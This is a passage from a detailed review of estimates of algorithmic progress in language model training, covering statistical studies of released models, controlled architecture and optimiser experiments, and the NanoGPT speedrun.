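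The direct comparisons make a ninefold error seem unlikely, because they use no value of β and still show the compute needed for a given score halving every 12 to 17 months. But they are also subject to selection, since a model that matches an old score with little compute probably comes from a developer with unusually good methods. Ho said the criticism could be "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Whitfill thinks it applies to almost every estimate drawn from released models, which would include the newer ones, and he recommends experiments in which researchers set the algorithm and the compute themselves.

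## Statistical estimates from models released since 2023

Studies of newer language models measure capability by scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) rather than by loss on a fixed text. Most of the models they cover have been through post-training, but few developers publish how much compute it used. Like the WikiText study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, these studies estimate a rate of software progress in the wide sense.

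Researchers have estimated the rate of progress in two ways. Some choose a level of capability and track how the minimum training compute needed to reach it changes over time. Others fit a formula that relates capability to compute and release date, then calculate the rate from its constants. In an Epoch AI post, Anson Ho calls these approaches "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". Published rates range from about 3 to 60 times a year, and the first approach tends to give higher ones.

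### The cheapest model at each level

Suppose the first model to reach a certain score took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another reached it a year later with 10²⁴, and a third a year after that with 10²³. On a graph of training compute (log scale) against release date, the three models lie on a straight line that falls tenfold a year. The researcher ignores any model that needed more compute than an earlier one to reach that score.

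The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the highest overall rate. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for models from 2023 to 2025. He fitted a separate trend for each level of the index. In the median trend, the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. An average of the slopes, weighted by Scher's judgement, gave 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly 60-fold. A few very steep trends can raise an average far above the median, so 16 is the safer summary of the same data. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2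 to 200.

Very steep lines are common when each is fitted to only a few models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on ten overlapping levels of their own capability scale, with 6 to 12 models at each level. The ten estimated rates were 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400 times a year. The level that gave 300 shared two-thirds of its range with a level that gave 10. They consider the approach quite unreliable and use the median rate of 10 only as a check.

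They also give an example of how it can fail. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would show the compute needed for that performance falling about 244 million-fold a year (5¹²). But the difference arose because two companies used different amounts of compute on similar products at about the same time.

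Chance differences between models, such as their developers' budgets, matter less when the models were released further apart. In a post for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU. Judging by how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year. This estimate rests on one pair of models and one exam.

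### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The falling lines measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the resources needed to reproduce an existing capability decline. In frontier progress, the best models gain capabilities that no earlier model had. Better software contributes to both, but not necessarily equally.

The two rates are equal if new software cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. A method that reaches an old level of capability with a tenth of the compute would then also make the largest training run as good as one ten times larger. Distillation makes the rates differ, because it reduces the compute needed to reproduce an old capability without improving the most capable models. Ho notes in an Epoch AI post that if the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation will not give a more capable model for the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

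Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that laboratories with little compute can copy innovations from the leading laboratories or train on the outputs of rivals' models, but that this mainly helps them catch up. To overtake the leaders, they would have to invent better algorithms and improve their data faster than the leaders do.

A catch-up rate of 16 or 60 therefore overstates how much software improves the best models if much of the catch-up comes from distillation or copying. But it is the more useful figure for estimating how soon a small developer could afford to reproduce today's leading model.

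*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the price of running a model of a given ability by a factor of about 3 each year. This does not confirm the estimates of about 3 for training, because a developer can lower the price of running a model by training a small model for longer, which raises the training compute.

### One scale for many benchmarks

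Ho, Denain and colleagues built their capability scale because individual benchmarks don't stay useful for long. New models soon get nearly everything right on an easy benchmark, and old models get nearly everything wrong on a hard one, so no single test can compare models from several years apart. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

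C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image models, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The formula can rank two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

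Dates and compute play no part in this fit, so both are available for a second formula:

C_m = k × log(F_m) + b

F_m is the model's training compute, k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the model's software. Compute grew and software improved over the same period, which makes it hard to estimate k and b together. So Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from families of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. Only three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k was 0.168. Among the best models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

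They also tried several other methods.

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, k from the LLaMA families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Models with the best software at each date, same k | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Best models, distilled ones included | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| Best models, k from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
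| Cheapest model at each level | 10× | 2× to 400× |

Much of the disagreement comes from k, which measures how much capability rises with compute. Estimating k from the LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families gives rates of 5 and 4, but LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Capability rose less with compute in that family, and the formula attributes any gain that compute does not explain to software. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not find the reason and are more suspicious of that result. Estimating k from all the models together lowers the rate to 2.7, but they think this k is too high. Later models tend to have both more compute and better software, so some of the software's benefit is counted as an effect of compute.

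Better software accounts for slightly more than half of the progress at the frontier, according to the central estimates. With constant compute, it would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with the total gain of 0.55 units a year. The other 0.25 units would require about 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports. But estimates of the gain at constant compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so software's share could be from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

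### Time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, in the time it takes a person, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, software multiplies training compute, and the time horizon rises as a fixed power of the product:

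growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of software)

The growth rates here are exponential, and γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon when compute increases by one percent. Researchers can observe the growth of compute and of the time horizon, so they only need an estimate of γ to calculate the growth of software.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. After they adjusted for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in time horizon. This rose to 95 percent when they corrected for models with an inefficient balance of parameters and tokens. They estimate software progress at about 3.5 times a year, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 40 according to Ho's Epoch AI post.

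This result is less independent of the benchmark studies than it looks. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the time horizons of the Qwen models from ordinary benchmark scores, and they measured those of the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. Ho, Denain and colleagues also derived their rate of 20 from Llama 3.1, so the two studies reached very different rates from overlapping evidence. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. Comparing the sizes therefore does not show what a developer would gain by increasing parameters and data together.

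The estimate of 3.5 also depends on the seven-month doubling time. METR's researchers saw signs that the doubling time had shortened to about four months in 2024. If γ and the growth of compute stayed the same, software must have improved faster than estimated.

### Differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much developers' software differs at a given date. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted the formula

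log-odds of the score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds is ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The period effect captures progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect captures what one company does better across its models, such as through better datasets, fine-tuning or stronger teacher models. The model effect covers whatever the other terms do not explain. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

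An effect is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(effect/β). The effect for the latest period (July 2024 to March 2025) is 0.692 relative to the earliest (October 2022 to September 2023), so shared progress was equivalent to using 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5 times a year. But the effect for the period in between is 0.702, so all of the measured improvement had occurred by the first half of 2024.

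The gaps between developers are much larger. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, while Microsoft and Nvidia get about 61 times as much. Models from the same developer also differ widely. After adjusting for date, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, this spread is 186-fold, and shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute.

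Part of the 41-fold spread probably comes from low-compute fine-tuning rather than differences in how models were trained from scratch. Most of the 809 models are versions of 211 base models, so the dataset contains far fewer separate training runs than models. Mertens and colleagues usually assign each version its base model's training-token count.

Across the whole dataset, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores, developer effects explain 14 percent, and 47 percent remains unexplained. At the frontier, the paper attributes much more to compute, 80 to 90 percent of performance differences. This figure comes from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest period of the data, and GPT-4.5, the best in the latest. Compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. These percentages are not shares of the improvement between the two models, and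 they depend on how small a model the calculation starts from, because a log scale has no natural zero.

Their breakdown of changes between models avoids that problem. The table shows it for the two best models and for two small models trained with unusually little compute for their ability.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
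| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30 to 85 percent. The increase in compute alone would have produced a larger gain, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, release date and developer predicted. Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B score about the same, at 17 and 18 percent, but Minitron 4B used about a fiftieth of the compute. Progress shared across developers and Nvidia's own advantages made up the difference in roughly equal parts. If small developers are included, the compute needed to reach that level fell about 8,000-fold.

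Mertens and colleagues find that software matters greatly for catching up but only modestly at the frontier. The evidence for the frontier is weaker because it depends heavily on using Llama 2 70B as the starting point. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier models, compute would have grown only 56-fold over the two and a half years their dataset covers. Llama 2 70B was the best model in their data at the start, but not the best in the world, since GPT-4 had already come out in March 2023. Much of the 5,000-fold increase is therefore probably the gap between a mid-sized open model and a very large proprietary one, rather than growth at the frontier.

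The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also a guess, because OpenAI has not published it. Mertens and colleagues took their figures for the large proprietary models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website whose estimates they call very uncertain. When they repeated the analysis without those models, the best late model was DeepSeek V3, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute still made the largest contribution, at +1.5, followed by shared progress at +0.7. But the figures for this check are inconsistent. The published total is +2.5, the two models' scores imply +1.8, and the four contributions add up to only +1.2. The check therefore supports the claim that compute contributed the most, but not a precise estimate of its share.

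The results also depend on the value of β. Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula separately to the 61 larger models among the 122 from major developers. In that group, ten times the compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds, and the latest period adds 0.799. Shared progress was then worth 51 times the compute instead of 7.5, and compute's contribution between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 falls from 2.9 to 1.7, out of a total difference of 2.5. Among the 61 smaller models, shared progress was worth only 1.7 times the compute. Both groups are too small for either result to replace the main one, but the estimate of shared progress clearly depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

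### Sources of error

**Reasoning models** may explain part of the disagreement about the frontier. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, which raises their scores without a matching rise in recorded training compute. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in the data of Ho, Denain and colleagues was a reasoning model, and their formula counts the gains from reasoning as software progress. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they lacked figures for the compute those models use when answering. Including them lowered the estimated contribution of compute to progress at the frontier, though compute remained the largest factor.

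Distillation affects every estimate that counts only a model's own training run. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs, so its fiftyfold saving leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled, and putting them back changed the central rate only from 6 to 5. This check may miss some distilled models, because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from a larger one. Training on text written by other models raises the same problem, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not tell how much of this text recent models had used.

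Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing 9 recent benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published results with 10 on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published group, equivalent to less than three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, since random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. This is evidence against severe tuning to particular tests, but it does not rule out improvement concentrated in the kinds of skill that benchmarks measure, because both groups consist of benchmarks.

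Whitfill's objection to the WikiText study also applies to the newer estimates. If developers with better software buy more compute, or less, a regression misattributes gains between software and compute. Taking k from model families with a single recipe largely avoids this error in k, which is a good reason to prefer Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate of 6 to the 20 from their regression. Which developers happen to be at the frontier in a given year can still distort the estimate.

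The developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' formula account for lasting differences between companies, but not for a company saving its best methods for its largest runs. If companies did this, the estimate of β would be too high, and shared progress would have been equivalent to more than 7.5 times the compute. If the true β were half the estimate, for example, the same period effect would be equivalent to 56 times the compute.

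These formulas also assume that better software gives the same multiplicative gain at every scale. Mertens and colleagues checked this by letting β change over time. Their estimate rose from 0.64 in the earliest period to 0.77 and then 0.80, but the standard errors were larger than the increases, so the data are compatible with either no change or a substantial one. Ho, Denain and colleagues had too few frontier models at different scales to run such a test.

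### Anson Ho's overall estimate

In an Epoch AI post, Ho reviews most of these studies and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. His estimate covers all training compute, including post-training, for which there is too little public data to calculate a trend, so it is an informed opinion rather than a statistical result. He says the number might change from one day to the next. He is more confident that the rate is several-fold a year, because different approaches all allow for rates that high and he doubts that this is a coincidence.

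However, the approaches share much of their evidence. MIRI's study and the one by Ho, Denain and colleagues both use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and two of the studies derive their slopes partly from Llama 3.1. Errors in the shared data could move several estimates in the same direction. The datasets also end in 2025, so the rates do not cover models released in 2026.

If software efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's software would have to be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho does not think the two models' designs differ nearly enough for new algorithms alone to explain that.

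## Controlled tests of architectures and training methods

Researchers who train their own models can avoid the selection problem that Whitfill identified in records of released models. But they can rarely afford to train models close to the size of commercial ones, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used such experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The paper's own estimate has fallen with revision, from 6,930-fold in the abstract published with ICML, a leading machine learning conference, to 3,360-fold in a later version. Commentary on the paper mostly quotes the first version, including a figure of about 21,000-fold that extends the estimate to the compute of 2025.

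### Reversing one improvement at a time

The oldest design in the tests is the LSTM, short for "long short-term memory". It processes text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, which has to hold any information from earlier text. At each step, learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add. The Transformer instead uses an operation called attention to compare each token with the earlier tokens in the passage and draw information directly from the relevant ones, so it doesn't have to fit earlier text into a fixed-size memory. It can also process every token of a training passage at the same time, which suits modern chips.

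Developers have changed many parts of the Transformer since 2017. To measure the effect of these changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then replaced one part at a time with an older version, retuning the learning rate each time. They compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. This is a very low standard, since a model with that loss typically gives the right token a probability of about half a percent.

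| Change | What the part does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Turns errors into parameter adjustments | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position codes | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Shapes the output of each unit | 1.17× |
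| RMSNorm instead of layer norm | Simplifies the normalising step | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how the size of the adjustments changes during training | under 1.05× |

These gains do not multiply. Multiplying the separate gains from four kinds of change (normalisation, position codes, SwiGLU and the schedule) gives a combined gain of 3.55 times. But when Gundlach and colleagues trained a "retro" Transformer with all four reversed at once, the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. They attribute this to the parts of each design suiting one another, so that a single old part does more harm in a modern network than it did in the network it came from.

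The size of the shortfall depends on how the gains are estimated. Curves fitted to models of many sizes give 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, which are still below the products. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate total progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers proposing an improvement usually report a larger gain than later comparisons do, which inflates the estimate further.

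For improvements they could not test, the researchers took estimates from other research. They credited better datasets with a gain of about 3 times, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) with 1.6 times, and mixture-of-experts designs with 2 times. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have more parameters without needing more compute per token. Multiplied by the measured gain of 7.9 times, these estimates give a total of about 76 times. A gain of 22,000 times would require another factor of 290.

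### Gains that grow with scale

An improvement that helps large models more than small ones could supply the missing factor without showing up in a test at one small size. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. All of them learned from C4, a collection of web text, with 40 training tokens per parameter. The best results at each level of compute fitted these curves:

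LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Retro Transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9/C^0.089

Modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the floor on the loss for this text. The Transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, and to reach a lower loss within the tested range, it needed 29 times as much. The rounded exponents imply that the LSTM's compute requirement grows as the Transformer's raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, so the ratio between them grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

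The two Transformers have nearly the same scaling exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so the changes made since 2017 shift the curve sideways and barely alter its slope. Gundlach and colleagues treat these gains as independent of scale. If the difference in exponents is real, it would increase the efficiency gain by less than a factor of two over a millionfold increase in compute.

The runs also provide some evidence about data efficiency. Both designs were trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so a run that used less compute had both a smaller model and less text. If compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens for both designs, the Transformer's 29-fold saving in compute implies that it needed about a fifth as much text (1/√29) as an LSTM with the same loss.

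Earlier experiments give mixed support for the difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. A 2022 translation study by Bansal and colleagues found little difference between architectures, including mixtures of the two, but it measured how error falls with more data, not more compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team draws on a literature review and some small tests to reach the related conclusion that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

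### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The second improvement whose value grew with scale is Chinchilla's balance between parameters and tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. For a given amount of compute C, Kaplan's advice translates into these sizes:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

They put this N and D into the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to predict the loss. Then they calculated the minimum compute needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of N and D, and divided the compute for the original N and D by that minimum.

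They used the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, which Besiroglu and colleagues later found to be faulty. The table gives the gain with both the original and the corrected constants.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million | 6 billion | 1.0× | 1.0× |
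| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4× | 2.2× |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 18× | 7.7× |

Kaplan's rule happens to be almost exactly right at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer working at that scale would have lost nothing by following it. The loss becomes serious only in much larger runs. This may explain why nobody corrected the rule until 2022, since showing that it was wrong required many expensive training runs.

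Real developers probably lost less than the table implies because they did not follow the rule strictly. With Gopher's compute, the rule would have called for about 720 billion parameters and 116 billion tokens, but Gopher's actual design was much closer to the best balance. Ho and colleagues later estimated, from released models, a gain of only 1.25 to 1.6 times.

### Extrapolating to the compute of 2023

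To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
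| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Developers who could afford ever larger training runs therefore saw much faster software progress than those whose runs stayed small.

A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. The total is still 6.5 times lower than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations they did not test, or errors in their slopes could explain the difference. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the gain from rebalancing would be about 2.3-fold instead of 3.7-fold, and the total would fall to roughly 2,100-fold.

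The LSTM result matters most and is the least certain. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP, so the 352-fold gain depends on extrapolating a straight line. In an Epoch AI post about the first version, Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The estimate for 2023 therefore extends the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. Ho adds that the way gains depend on scale might change with scale.

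Gundlach and colleagues tested this sensitivity by shrinking or widening the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent. When they required the altered curve to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second range is less informative because the altered curves no longer fit the experiments, but even the first range spans a factor of 74. The Transformer and Chinchilla's balance still accounted for most of the gain in every case. The experiments are thus better evidence of where the gain came from than of how large it was.

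The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate for each design, trying eight rates at each of eleven sizes and using the results to set the rate for every other size. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer ones at every scale. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had been standard for LSTMs, but removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in their test.

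This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The LSTM recipe sent corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, although the training passages were 128 tokens long. A longer span might have helped. Gundlach and colleagues accept that some untried combination of settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Researchers long thought SGD, the older optimiser, was unsuited to Transformers, until others found settings that made it nearly competitive.

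The extrapolated 352 also conflicts with the historical data. Ho and colleagues estimated 9.6 for the Transformer, and 352 is about ten times the upper end of their interval. Some of the difference may arise because they compared the Transformer with all the other designs in their dataset, while the experiments compared it with a generic LSTM of a kind available in 2012. The conflict would also be smaller if the slope became less favourable to the Transformer at larger scale, which neither study can rule out.

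### How the baseline changes the rate

A single number cannot describe an improvement whose gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new method needs C/f(C). For the change from LSTMs to Transformers, f(C) rises with C.

This can make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't changed. Suppose a company trains mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design for several years, using more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year, because larger runs benefit more from the Transformer's steeper curve. Compared with dense Transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero.

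Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much compute the Transformer has saved, including savings that became available only when developers bought more chips. The comparison with dense Transformers shows whether the company has found a better method since it adopted its current one. The second comparison is the relevant one for the claim that new algorithms continue to drive progress, because a high rate against LSTMs could come mostly from using one old invention at larger scale.

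It is less clear how much this effect distorted the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Their dataset has many Transformers from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute, as a reader noted in a comment on a post about the experiments. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a statistical fit should in principle have shown no progress. In practice, newer models also tended to be larger, which makes the effects of date and compute hard to separate.

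The zero in the mixture-of-experts example also depends on Gundlach and colleagues' assumption of a constant 2-fold gain, which later work has challenged. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain over dense models grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. With either result, the models in the example would improve each year relative to dense Transformers, even though their design never changed.

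The two papers disagree considerably about the size of the gain, because the larger estimate is for the smaller amount of compute. If a sevenfold gain replaced the assumed twofold gain in the total for 2023, the 3,360-fold estimate would become about 11,800-fold, and nearly all of it would depend on scale. But that would probably count some later progress too early, because Gundlach and colleagues place the better methods for increasing the number of experts after 2023.

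### Tests of optimisers

Optimisers seem to behave differently from architectures. SGD adjusts each parameter in proportion to how strongly it affects the current error. AdamW also keeps a running record for each parameter and uses it to set that parameter's step size. A fair comparison needs different settings for the two. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD trained Transformers very badly with more than 128 passages per batch. With 64 per batch and other settings recommended by recent research, AdamW's advantage was only 1.67 times.

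They then trained Transformers of different sizes with each optimiser and found little difference in slope, so AdamW's advantage stayed roughly constant over the range they tested. A 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues also found that the choice between SGD and Adam, AdamW's predecessor, did not change the exponent for data. The newer evidence is limited because the SGD runs were unstable and all the models were small.

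Muon, a more recent optimiser, treats the adjustments to each layer as a matrix and evens them out so that a few directions do not dominate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a scaling study by Liu and colleagues (2025) that found little change in slope for Muon too. An optimiser with a constant gain is still useful, but the gain does not increase as developers buy more compute, so it cannot explain a gain of thousands of times.

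### The NanoGPT speedrun

Muon came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which amateurs and professionals try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every run uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and training text from the FineWeb dataset, and ends when the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on a separate sample of that text. The starting point was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimiser, the settings and the code. Because the source of the text and the target stay the same, better datasets cannot explain the gains.

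METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over those records, training time fell from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6× |

Much of the 31-fold gain came from adopting methods that researchers elsewhere already used. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, relied on an idea invented for the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. METR later found that training time fell by 57 percent between January 2025 and April 2026, a speedup of about 2.3 times. No single change in that period contributed more than 8 percent.

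Training time also depends on how efficiently the code runs, not just on the learning algorithm. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) treats the records as a mixture of algorithmic ideas and code written to suit the hardware. For example, adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool that runs attention more efficiently, gained 30 percent in one record. Other records changed the network itself. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, several of a Transformer's attention units often end up only looking at the previous token, so contestants added a small module that does this with less computation.

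Two analyses cited by METR separate these effects by comparing the latest records with OpenAI's 2019 training of GPT-2. Whitfill estimates that training is 707 times faster on the same hardware, including the gains from using chips more fully. Gundlach estimates a 75-fold fall in cost. Both find that the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years this compounds to a reduction of roughly 27 to 41 times, so much of the 707-fold speedup came from performing operations faster instead of needing fewer of them.

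The contest is good evidence that better methods can save a lot of compute with the same source of text, but it provides little evidence about models a thousand times larger. Some records depend on details of one small network and one exact target. Others use methods that have proved more general, such as Muon, which the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted. METR also warns that the list of records includes only successes. The two prolific contestants it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

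### Byrnes's accounting

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to make a stronger claim. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that better core learning algorithms have probably increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the correction of Kaplan's rule. A tenfold increase would be about 30 percent a year. Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and has no experience of training language models.

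His total is the rough product of three estimates. He estimates a gain of about 3 times from mixture-of-experts designs, raising the figure of 2 because newer versions have extra refinements. He allows at most 1.5 times for SwiGLU, normalisation, rotary position codes, learning-rate schedules and tokenisers together, and another 2 times for improvements that the experiments did not cover. He is more sceptical about tokenisers than Gundlach and colleagues. Their figure of about 1.6 times comes from a study that, as he reads it, compared good practice with the use of an English-only tokeniser on multilingual text. The tokeniser of nanochat, a recent small model, compresses text only 0 to 15 percent better than GPT-2's.

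Byrnes allows for other improvements in language models. He puts methods for handling long passages in a separate category because he cannot estimate their value. He also separates out better data, new kinds of post-training, and engineering that makes fuller use of chips. This engineering can save a lot, but only until the chips are fully used. Much of it merely restores efficiency that developers lose when they connect more chips.

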